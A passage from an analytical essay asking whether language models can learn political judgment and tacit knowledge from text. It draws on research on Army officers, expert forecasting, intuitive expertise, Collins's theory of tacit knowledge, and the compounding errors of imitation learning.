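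These results support Sternberg a little. The verbal test and the managers' test together explained about 4% of the variation in peers' overall ratings of company commanders, and adding the Army test raised this to 10%. For superiors' overall ratings of platoon leaders, adding the Army test raised the figure from about 2% to 4%. Company commanders with higher verbal scores got lower ratings from their subordinates on all three scales, so those subordinates were apparently not just rewarding cleverness. But a single verbal test is a rough measure of general intelligence, and a fuller set of tests might explain some of what the Army test seems to add.

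Neither Gottfredson's view nor Sternberg's gives much support to the argument that the skill can't be conveyed in text. If Gottfredson is right, officers score well largely by reasoning about a written problem, which they could do without much experience. If Sternberg is right, they have knowledge that intelligence doesn't supply, but his team got officers to describe it and printed it in a questionnaire, which a language model can also take.

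### Political skill at work

The Political Skill Inventory is a simpler, self-report measure. In the standard version, which Gerald Ferris and his colleagues published in 2005, people say how far they agree with 18 statements about understanding other people, influencing them, building networks and appearing sincere.

*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (2015), by Timothy Munyon and colleagues, combined the results of many studies of political skill. People who scored higher tended to be more productive and more satisfied with their jobs, and to have better reputations and more successful careers. Political skill still predicted task performance after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and the main personality traits.

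These results suggest that political skill is real and benefits the people who have it. They are less informative about how much it improves the work, because employers often measure performance by asking a supervisor, and somebody who is good at influencing people will presumably also influence the supervisor. People may also misjudge themselves, although Psotka and colleagues found mildly reassuring evidence in a reanalysis of the Army data. Among 93 of the captains, self-ratings of leadership matched tacit-knowledge scores better than ratings by superiors or peers did.

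The inventory also can't show whether the skill was learned. A person who gets on well with everyone at forty may have been much the same at twenty. Most of the people in these studies also had ordinary jobs. Unlike the leader with five undecided members, an office worker with a good network doesn't usually face opponents who are trying to undo their work.

### Presidents

Historians and political scientists regularly rank American presidents, which gives researchers a rough measure of presidential performance. In *Ready to Lead on Day One* (2010), John Balz compared these rankings with the presidents' earlier political careers and found little sign that more experience led to a higher ranking. James Buchanan, who usually ranks near the bottom, had been a congressman, a senator, secretary of state and minister to both Russia and Britain. Abraham Lincoln, who usually ranks near the top, had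 served eight years in the Illinois legislature and a single term in Congress.

There have been too few presidents for this to be strong evidence that experience doesn't help. With about 40 presidents, a correlation must exceed roughly .31 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If experience helped presidents as much as tacit knowledge seemed to help platoon leaders, with a true correlation of .20, a study of this size would miss the effect about three times in four.

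Rankings of presidents also reflect things other than judgment. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that presidents rank higher if they served longer, led the country through a war or were assassinated. And inexperienced candidates who become president may be unusually able, which would make experience look less useful than it is.

Experience might also affect how much presidents vary in quality, not just their average quality. Gautam Mukunda argued in *Indispensable* (2012) that a long career in high office filters out unusual people. Presidents who had bypassed that filter tended to be at either end of the rankings. If he is right, a party that picks an experienced candidate is less likely to get a disastrous president, but also less likely to get a great one like Lincoln. This effect would come from selection, however, and could occur even if leaders learned nothing from experience.

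In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders asks whether experienced advisers can make up for a president's inexperience. She mainly compares the two American wars against Iraq. Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz held senior posts in both. George H. W. Bush, who fought the first, had run the CIA, represented the United States at the United Nations and in China, and been vice president for eight years. His son, who began the second, had been governor of Texas.

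Saunders argues that an experienced president can monitor advisers better because he knows which assumptions to question, and that advisers prepare more carefully because they expect those questions. An inexperienced president with the same advisers gets less out of them and may not realise it. If Saunders is right, people who lack skill themselves can gain only so much by hiring skilled people. The same would apply to an AI system that hires people to deal with politicians, since it would need some skill to tell whether they were doing it well.

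But the two wars also differed in other ways. In 1990 Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, while the second war came after the attacks of September 2001 and aimed to overthrow the Iraqi government. With only two cases, we cannot separate the effects of the father's experience from those of the other differences. Saunders's account of how advisers behave is plausible, but the comparison can only illustrate it.

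Some experience may even make leaders more dangerous. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied the backgrounds of national leaders from many countries and reported in 2014 that those who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were especially likely to start military conflicts. Perhaps their service taught them what an army can do, but not what often goes wrong in combat. They may also have favoured force before they joined.

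### What expertise adds to forecasts

Most political decisions depend on a forecast, such as whether a member will keep his word or a foreign government will back down. Philip Tetlock tested political forecasts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, then compared their forecasts with what happened.

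Tetlock's specialists did only slightly better than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were hardly more accurate about their own region than about others. They did beat a group of undergraduates who had read only a short summary of each case. It seems that some knowledge helps a good deal, but that more soon adds little. Tetlock compared his specialists to attentive readers of good newspapers, who get their knowledge from text.

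Many of the experts were also overconfident, which made their forecasts worse. The squared difference between the forecast probability and the result illustrates Tetlock's scoring. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose an expert's favoured outcomes happen 60% of the time.

| Probability the expert states | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
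| 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

This expert knows something, since she is right more often than not. But if she always says she is 90% sure, her forecasts are worse than those of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Tetlock found that this overconfidence was worst among people who explained everything with one big idea. Those who combined many ideas and often changed their minds forecast better, though television producers were less likely to contact them.

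More hopeful evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for an American intelligence agency from 2011, with thousands of volunteers. Most questions had an answer within months, and everyone could see their scores. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and the best 2% of forecasters stayed well ahead in later years. Most were amateurs in the subjects they forecast. They had much less experience of politics than the experts Tetlock had studied earlier, but they had found out far more often when their forecasts were wrong.

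### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of this question. Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions:

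- The environment is regular enough that the cues a person can notice are reliably related to what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those relationships, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker has plenty of luck, but good players can learn the odds because the deck stays the same. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting failed the first condition, regularity. They also warned that people feel confident whenever their impressions form a coherent story, so confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

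When Kahneman was a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he and his colleagues watched groups of candidates carry a log over a wall and judged from this who would make a good officer. Reports from the officer school later showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, but the psychologists felt as sure about the next group as they had about the earlier ones.

A whip who counts votes meets both conditions fairly well. Members differ, but each tends to behave consistently from vote to vote, and the official record shows within hours who kept a promise. A whip who dealt with five doubtful promises at each of 20 close votes a year would get 100 chances a year to learn how an unreliable promise sounds. About 40 cases would normally be enough to distinguish hunches that are right 70% of the time from hunches that are right 50% of the time, so he could know within five months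 whether to trust his hunches.

Even the whip's feedback is flawed. If he doubts a member's promise, he will probably ring the member again. If the member then turns up, the whip can't tell whether the call worked or his doubt was mistaken. Kahneman and Klein retell an extreme case of a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting them.

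A leader who starts a war meets neither condition. She may do it once or twice in her life, against different enemies. The results take years to appear, and by then many other things have affected them. She never learns what would have happened if she had waited. She can also make the doctor's error, because a neighbour she treats as an enemy may become one and seem to prove her right.

Other decisions fall between these two.

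| Decision | How often a leader makes it | When the result comes | What she does not find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a promised vote is firm | Many times a year | Within days | Whether a second call changed it |
| What a colleague will accept in a bargain | Many times a year | Days or weeks | Whether he would have taken less |
| When to call an election | A few times in a career | Weeks | How another date would have gone |
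| Whether to start a war | Once or twice, if ever | Years | What would have happened without it |

Experience should improve judgment most in the first two rows. In the last two, a leader will remember her successes and failures but won't be able to tell skill from luck, so experience will mostly make her more confident. She may still learn some parts of these decisions well, such as how to run a campaign or how long it takes to move an army.

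Kahneman and Klein added that the same professional often has real expertise in some tasks and none in others, and may not notice where that expertise ends. Lyndon Johnson is a possible example. As leader of the Senate in the 1950s, he was famous for predicting votes, after years of counting them in advance and seeing whether he was right. He had no such practice with decisions about war when, as president, he sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. But recordings of his phone calls from the year before show that he already doubted the war could be won, so overconfidence explains at most part of that decision.

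The leader with the undecided members used both kinds of judgment in the same ten minutes. If she has been in politics for twenty years, she has probably heard hundreds of promises like the one that came too fast and found out each time whether the member kept it, so she has good reason to trust her judgment of this one. She has much less reason to trust her belief that it was the right day for the vote, because she saw how the vote went that afternoon but not how it would have gone on Tuesday.

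## What text leaves out and what a model can infer from it

A leader who has heard hundreds of promises may judge them well without having written about how she does it. Whether a language model could learn this skill from text depends partly on why she hasn't. She may be unable to explain it, nobody may have asked her, or she may not want her opponents to find out.

### Why knowledge stays unwritten

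In the Army project on officers' tacit knowledge, Hedlund and colleagues gave four reasons why such knowledge goes unstated. Some of it concerns patterns that nobody can reduce to a rule, as when a commander recognises an opportunity in the layout of a battlefield but cannot define it. Some depends heavily on its context, such as one senior officer's moods, and has little use elsewhere. Some has become routine, like a driver's coordination of hands and feet. The rest is spread among people who each know a part, so nobody can state the whole until someone collects it.

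Politics adds at least two more reasons why text is incomplete. Memoirists have a motive to improve the story, and politicians keep secrets, which are missing from the text even if they aren't strictly tacit. Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe a similar gap in science in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* Research groups have little incentive to share know-how that gives them an advantage, and published papers almost never record what didn't work. Political failures are often easier to find, because opponents publicise lost votes. But when a leader counts her votes and quietly drops a bill, there may be as little record of it as of a failed experiment.

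In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what makes it hard to make explicit. People could state relational tacit knowledge but don't, perhaps because they are hiding it or don't realise the other person lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and Collins thinks a person can get it only by taking part in the group's life.

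| Reason or kind | Political example | Could text reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that resists rules | Sensing that a party is about to turn on its leader | Partly, if a learner sees many cases and their outcomes |
| Dependence on context | One member's wish that the leader ask him in person | Only if someone wrote about that member |
| Routine | A committee chair who cuts speakers off at the right moment without thinking about it | Often, because a verbatim record shows what the chair did |
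| Distribution among people | Twenty whips who each know a few members well | Yes, if someone gathers their notes or questions them |
| Secrecy | A private deal to trade a vote for a road | Sometimes, through leaks, archives or an otherwise puzzling vote |
| Self-serving memoirs | A minister who claims to have planned a lucky election date | Partly, by comparison with rivals' accounts and dated letters |
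| Relational (Collins) | Everyone in the building knows that a certain clerk really sets the agenda | Yes, once someone has a reason to write it down |
| Somatic (Collins) | Keeping a steady voice while bluffing | Text can describe it but not supply the ability |
| Collective (Collins) | Knowing how rude a joke this parliament will tolerate this year | Disputed, and hardest for recent changes |

The two lists overlap, since secrets and most knowledge of a colleague's quirks are relational in Collins's sense. Somatic knowledge matters least here, because a system that writes messages doesn't need to keep its voice steady. The patterns and collective knowledge are the serious obstacles.

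The Army researchers first looked for tacit knowledge in print, in an early literature review for the project that Hedlund and colleagues later reported on. They found academic research almost useless for this. A standard handbook of leadership gave less than one of its 923 pages to research on what leaders know about leading. Trade journals, "lessons learned" publications and memoirs were more useful, and contained rules such as making the phone call yourself when you send a soldier to someone else for help. The researchers counted these rules as tacit because officers usually learn them with little support.

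Even so, the review called these publications a poorer source than interviews. One lieutenant told the researchers that his soldiers were always busy when he drove up to the motor pool, but when he walked there one day, a few more of them were standing around with coffee. He began walking there occasionally, which let him check on them without seeming to distrust them.

Published advice also leaves out the conditions under which it applies. The interviewers found that people tended to begin with a maxim, such as that a good leader needs to know people, and gave details only when questioned. On giving a boss bad news, for example, a memoirist would probably write only that timing matters. The review gives a more detailed rule, that an officer should wait if it is Monday morning, rain stopped the boss's golf the day before, and the boss's staff seem nervous.

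### How prediction recovers what nobody states

The next piece of text, which a model learns to predict in pretraining, often depends on facts that the text so far doesn't mention. Let *s* stand for a possible hidden state of the situation. Then

*P*(next text | text so far) = Σ *P*(*s* | text so far) × *P*(next text | *s*, text so far),

where Σ means adding up over every possible *s*. The first factor is the probability of that hidden state given what the text says, and the second is the probability of the continuation if that state holds. A model doesn't have to carry out this sum, but if it predicts well, its answers will come close to the result.

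Suppose a news report describes a minister in trouble. He has either lost his party's support or kept it, and the two are equally likely. He resigns with probability 0.9 if he has lost it and 0.1 if he hasn't. Training measures the model's error as −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what actually came next, in units called bits. A model that can't tell the two states apart has to say 50%, and it loses 1 bit whatever happens. A model that knew the state would lose on average

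−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Training therefore favours anything that helps the model infer whether the minister still has support. Suppose colleagues' praise sounds stiff in 80% of reports about ministers who have lost support, but in only 20% of reports about ministers who still have it. A model that has learned this pattern can predict better than one that hasn't, though not as well as one that is told whether the minister has support.

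| What the model can tell | Probability it gives to resignation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 bit |
| Whether the praise is stiff | 74% if stiff, 26% if not | 0.83 bits |
| Whether he has lost support | 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits |

As with promises and votes, a model can infer the rule without anyone stating it if it has enough reports that contain the praise and, further on, the outcome.

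But if the two kinds of minister leave the same text behind, the loss stays at 1 bit however much the model reads. The order of the text also matters. Journalists usually announce a resignation in the first sentence, so a model reading the article never has to predict it from the events that led to it. Diaries and daily coverage give better practice because their writers didn't know the outcome.

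The incentive to learn any one clue may also be tiny. If a trillion tokens of training text contain 10,000 chances to use the stiff praise as a clue, learning it reduces the model's total prediction loss by about 1,700 bits, which is negligible at that scale. The model is more likely to learn the clue if the same skill is useful elsewhere. Telling sincere praise from dutiful praise presumably is useful elsewhere, since novels, obituaries and job references are full of both.

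MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more than writing it did. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down the result, but a model has to predict the result from the text before it. Similarly, a diarist can record a prime minister's decision without having foreseen it. So the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the level of the people who wrote the text.

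A model may still not get any further. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each scrambled code comes just before the text that produced it. Anyone can make such a list with ordinary software, but to predict the text from the code, a model would have to break the code, and good codes are designed to make that practically impossible. Yudkowsky's point removes one reason to expect models to stop at human level, but it doesn't establish how close they get to that level in politics.

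### What language teaches about colour

Studying people born blind is a way to test how much language can convey about colour without the experience of seeing it. Judy Kim and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

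In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models that had never processed an image arranged colour words in a way that corresponded, to a significant degree, to how people perceive the colours. The correspondence was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

If politics works the same way, a model should be better at understanding why a humiliated minister might cling to office than at knowing whether a particular minister will. The comparison is imperfect, since blind people live among sighted people and can ask them questions. Even an excellent understanding of colour also doesn't let a blind person see whether two socks match, and knowing what stiff praise implies doesn't let a model detect it in a phone call that nobody transcribed.

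### Clues and causes

A model might predict resignations because certain phrases often come before the word "resigned", or because something inside it tracks a minister's support. The difference would matter if politicians changed the way they praise one another. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) draws a similar distinction using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule isn't written anywhere in it but describes a structure that causes its behaviour.

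Budding contrasts this with merely conforming to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might give answers that fit both a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slitted pupils. The answers alone don't show which rule, if either, explains what the network does.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge: semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Roughly, a system's internal states must stand for something, they must have a form that the system's workings respond to, and the same internal cause must produce all the behaviour that a rule covers. He denied that neural networks could meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some already do. In one experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model internally so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that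 someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, although they had not edited anything about that walk.

This suggests that models can do more than match phrases, but it isn't evidence that they pick up unwritten knowledge, because many texts state where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds a rule, and a model could hold a rule in this way after training on a textbook that states it. A test closer to politics would be to find whatever in the model tracks the minister's support, reverse it, and see whether the model's predictions about his colleagues and donors change to match.

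### Rules that experts follow but don't state

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can extract experts' unstated knowledge. It uses excerpts from first- to fifth-grade maths lessons. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In an earlier project, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

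Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of these excerpts and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The version they used to train novices had eight steps, such as acknowledging the student's effort first and asking questions that lead the student to the mistake. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave each person one kind of guidance or none. Each of the 456 people in the final sample wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

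| Guidance the novices received | How far they scored below the experts, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account, in three steps | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| Steps from the lessons, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 (slightly above) |

Novices who used the model's unrestricted steps did better, by a statistically significant margin, than those who used the experts' own account. The improvement was mostly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

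The format may explain part of this. "Acknowledge the student's effort" is easy to follow, whereas encouragement is only one of about ten strategies listed in the experts' account. The advice was also fairly well known. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, ordinary teaching tips from two college websites scored about as well overall as the extracted steps, although the extracted steps did better on usefulness.

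The third row of the table may matter more for the argument from tacit knowledge. The model had seen none of the lessons, yet it wrote guidance that helped novices about as much as what the experts had told their interviewers. By this measure, its training text already contained roughly as much as those experts could put into words.

GPT-4o judged guidance that it had written itself, which could bias its scores, so Cho and colleagues checked it against eight experienced tutors. The tutors' rankings of replies agreed with GPT-4o fairly well overall (a correlation of .71) but less well on usefulness (.54). Results were broadly similar when other recent models did the scoring or repeated GPT-4o's part of the experiment, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, extracted nothing that improved its own replies.

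Teaching arithmetic is also a favourable case for inferring skill from text. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that expert behaviour in it is relatively observable and structured. The excerpts record both sides of the conversation, and someone had marked which replies came from experts. A party whip's phone calls, by contrast, usually leave no transcript, and nobody labels which ones were handled well.

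When several people each hold part of the knowledge, a model can also ask them. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a system that questions a company's employees one after another to work out what a table of data means. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without speaking to the only specialist. But other language models played the employees, and they had no reason to withhold information, while a party whip often has reason to conceal which members are wavering.

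### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins doubts that reading can replace the conversations in which experts form their judgments. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) base much of their argument on his earlier research among gravitational-wave physicists. Collins sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One remarked that the professor knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all recognised the paper as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

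The physicists said that they hadn't heard of the journal or the author, that he had achieved little, and that the paper and the journal kept citing the same few people. They also recognised the paper as another cranky attack on relativity, and something in its style put them off. Collins added that their training had taught them which journals to read and which to ignore. Collins and Thorne say that physicists acquire these criteria almost entirely by talking within small groups of experts. Models have no access to those conversations.

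Collins and Thorne report no test of whether a model could spot the fringe paper, and they concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone. That seems quite likely, because most of the physicists' reasons concern things that leave a written record. Anyone can look up an author's publications or who cites a journal, and the attacks on relativity have a long history in print.

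They answer that physicists would not accept a statistical substitute for judgment, since it would rule out every radical idea, including the good ones. Part of a physicist's skill is knowing which outsiders deserve a hearing. When Joe Weber claimed that a rival type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, physicists heard him out because he had earned their respect. But a good predictor could distinguish among unusual claims. It could learn that physicists listen to those from respected colleagues, and Weber's reputation is also in the written record.

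### The tests that Collins and Thorne did run

Collins and Thorne first asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. All of the models said no, though the paper's text mentions 18 models and its table lists 19. Science has reached a firm consensus on this question, so Collins and Thorne expect models to do well on it.

Their other test used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested in April 2025 recommended switching to win the car. The ten people whose answers they used all said that a survivor might prefer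 the goat, in which case it is better not to switch.

The difference of ten out of ten against none out of twenty is striking, but the comparison is not quite clean. Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen people who replied. Two had given an answer without a reason, and one of those answers was simply "yes", the same advice that the models gave. The other two were still arguing about the original puzzle. People may also assume that an odd detail in a question is there for a purpose.

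However, text does contain what the models missed. The value of food after a disaster is a common subject in novels and survival guides, so the models had probably encountered the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, rather than lacked access to it. Collins and Thorne acknowledge something like this under the name "overshadowing", where a model gives a famous answer despite a changed detail in the question. In an example they quote, someone altered Schrödinger's thought experiment by telling GPT-4o that the cat in the box with a nuclear isotope was already dead. When asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later, GPT-4o answered 50%.

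A model advising a politician could make the same mistake. If the situation looks like a textbook leadership challenge except for one unusual detail, the model may still give the textbook answer.

Collins and Thorne accept that better designs and training can improve models, but they think much of the apparent gain in cleverness comes from people writing about each new puzzle or from developers adding the answer by hand. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car, but it later got this right. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication. A newer model's success on it would not show who is right, because only puzzles that nobody has discussed could show that.

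Collins also tried a variant in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle", and they don't suggest that anyone had discussed that version before. This single success is weak evidence against their explanation.

Their account of how knowledge moves into print may be more important for politics. In the early days of one type of gas laser, scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its way of mounting the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. They could do this without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation became widely available only later.

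Collins and Thorne conclude that relational tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time, but that new practices keep creating more of it. If political skill develops in the same way, a model trained on text would have outdated knowledge of it rather than none. Its handicap would be like that of a politician who has spent a few years away from parliament, which is real but much smaller than that of someone who has never served there.

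### Learning a field by talking about it

Collins's own career is good evidence against the stronger versions of his argument. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one, and he coined the term "interactional expertise" for the mastery of a field's language and judgments that a person can gain by talking with its practitioners, without practising it.

*Sociologist Fools Physics Judges* (2006), a news report in *Nature*, describes a test in which the sociologist Harry Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the physicist's field. Nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

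Collins and colleagues ran similar games with other groups in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). Colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch couldn't pass as having it. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, whereas hardly anyone grows up among people who discuss perfect pitch.

So language can carry a great deal of expert judgment to someone who has never done the work. People can record and transcribe speech, so a model might learn some of this judgment from transcripts. Collins and Thorne partly accept this. They can imagine a model that joins the physicists and picks up understanding as Collins did, but they think it would still lack something. Collins never had a general apprenticeship in physics, and they believe this limits his ability to make the physicists' judgments. They also stress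 that people learn from talk in a structured order and within groups that control who belongs. A model that took in everyone's conversations would also learn from cranks.

In conversation, Collins could also ask what a remark meant, try out an opinion and see people wince, which a reader of a transcript cannot do. This interaction may matter more than whether the words are spoken or printed.

Political talk is written down more often than most talk. Parliaments publish their debates word for word, Lyndon Johnson secretly recorded his phone calls, and Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 released many of the messages that ministers and officials had sent each other. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation, so some of the talk they consider crucial is available to models. The sample is unrepresentative,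 though, because inquiries collect messages about disasters, and nobody publishes the calls a whip makes in an ordinary week to win over two members.

### The pull towards the average

*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in a journal's special issue on whether AI can do strategy, argues that even a model with access to all this talk might mostly repeat the common view. According to the article, models learn frequent patterns quickly and give little weight to rare ideas. The software that picks each next word then usually chooses from the most probable candidates, which makes unusual ideas even less likely to appear. The article acknowledges that "mean" is a loose metaphor, since a model doesn't literally output an average.

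The minister example shows where the metaphor misleads. A model that gave every minister the average chance of resigning would assign 50% and incur a loss of 1 bit each time, so training would push it to use the report's details about the particular minister. A model tends to produce the usual continuation for cases that resemble the one in the prompt, and a telling detail can make that continuation quite different from the common opinion about ministers.

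The second stage is a more serious problem. Suppose the model correctly puts the chance of resignation at 90%. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the model will write every time that the minister resigns, despite the 10% chance that the minister stays. A strategist who relied on such answers would never prepare for that outcome. The strategist could ask for probabilities or for several different outcomes, but would have to think of doing so.

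Advice is also less useful when everyone has it. *Mean Articulation Machines* takes its idea of strategy from business research, where a good strategy has to differ from what competitors already do. If both parties consult the same model about the same vote, each can guess what advice the other received.

The article makes the stronger claim that the design of current models puts strategic and scientific breakthroughs out of their reach. This looks doubtful at least in mathematics. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, who are generally sceptical about AI's discoveries, mention that language models have solved some of the famous problems compiled by Paul Erdős. They suggest that this is partly because mathematicians write down more of what they know than most scientists do. If so, the completeness of the written record matters at least as much as the design of the model. Mathematicians can also check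 a proof, which makes it safer to try unusual ideas. In politics, the written record is much less complete and ideas are much harder to check.

But most political work doesn't need a breakthrough. The leader with five undecided members needs to judge each of them correctly. The usual advice to count every "probably" as a no will be right about most of them, but wrong about a member who says "probably" to everything and always turns up. A model could allow for his habit only if someone had written it down.

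## Learning to act from records and from practice

Suppose someone had written down everything the leader knows about her party, including that member's habit. A model trained on those records might predict her decisions very well and still do badly in her place, because the records describe situations that her decisions led to, and the model's own decisions could lead to different ones.

Passive learning means learning from records of what others did, without acting oneself. Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars know its weaknesses well. They often begin by recording a human driver, because letting an untrained system learn by crashing is expensive.

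### How small errors grow

The simplest method is to train a system to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, and then have it act on its predictions. Suppose such a system takes over a negotiation with *T* steps, and that in the situations the expert encountered, it chooses wrongly with an average probability of *e* per step. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of bad steps it takes over the whole negotiation, beyond those the expert would take, can grow as *eT*².

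With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 20, the copier averages 4 bad steps in the worst case, although 1% of 20 steps is only 0.2. This happens if all the errors fall on the opening move. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps then means that the copier gets the opening wrong 20% of the time. If a bad opening insults the other side, the copier faces a situation that never arose in the expert's talks, and all 20 steps may go badly, for an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 bad steps. If the errors are spread evenly and one slip still ruins everything after it, the average is about 2.

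Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, the expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers before trying again. The extra cost is then at most roughly *ueT*, where *u* is the most that one slip can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 1, the cost in the example falls to 0.2.

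But *u* can be as large as *T*, as Ross and colleagues point out, and then the limit is 4 again. So correction helps most where mistakes are easy to repair. A politician can usually repair a clumsy sentence in a phone call, but even the best one can't make the other party forget a leaked list of wavering members.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic about plain copying. They assume that the copier uses the same rule for choosing actions at every step, is trained to reduce the same kind of prediction error as language models, and can represent the expert's rule exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the amount by which the copier falls short of the expert then grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*. Without further assumptions, corrections from the expert can't improve on that. In tests with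 a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert did not widen on longer tasks, once the rewards were put on a common scale.

The assumption that the copier can represent the expert's rule is the doubtful one in politics, because the rule may depend on the tone of phone calls that the copier never hears.

Language models drift as the older theory predicts. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that models trained by copying an expert get into situations less and less like the expert's as a task goes on. *TCOD* (2026) reports a similar widening gap between a student model and its teacher in a text-based game about household chores.

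Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the remedy on small models learning to fix software bugs. A larger model showed what it would have done at every turn. It also took some turns itself, mostly early in training, so that weak students would not fail before anything useful happened. The smaller of two students then solved 27.3% of the problems in a standard test. That was more than a student that only copied, and 3.9 percentage points more than one trained by the next-best method, which also taught the student in situations it had reached itself.

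In software, the teacher can be another model that answers thousands of questions cheaply, but in politics an experienced whip would have to review the machine's phone calls one by one. His advice might also be poor. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) notes that a teacher's corrections can become unreliable in contexts that only the student produces. For example, a whip who has never insulted a member at the start of a call may not know how to rescue a call that began with an insult.

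### Records that leave out the reason

Better prediction reduces compounding errors, but it does not help a learner copying an expert who acted on information missing from the records. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert which box holds the prize, so he always opens that one. The records show which box he opened and what he found, but not that he was told. A model trained on them learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it opens a box at random, predicts the prize with 100% probability, and finds the frog half the time.

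Postponed votes are a political version. Suppose that leaders hold a vote only when a private count looks good, which is half the time, and that 95% of those votes pass. If they had gone ahead after a bad count, only 15% would have passed. The records leave out the counts. A copier without a count will hold a vote about half the time, as the leaders did, and will expect a 95% chance of success. Its real chance is

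0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55.

When a leader calls a vote, her decision is evidence that she has the numbers. A model that copies her goes wrong if it treats its own decision to call a vote as the same kind of evidence, because a copied decision doesn't show whether the votes are there. Similarly, a language model that has just written "we have the votes" may continue as though a party whip had confirmed it.

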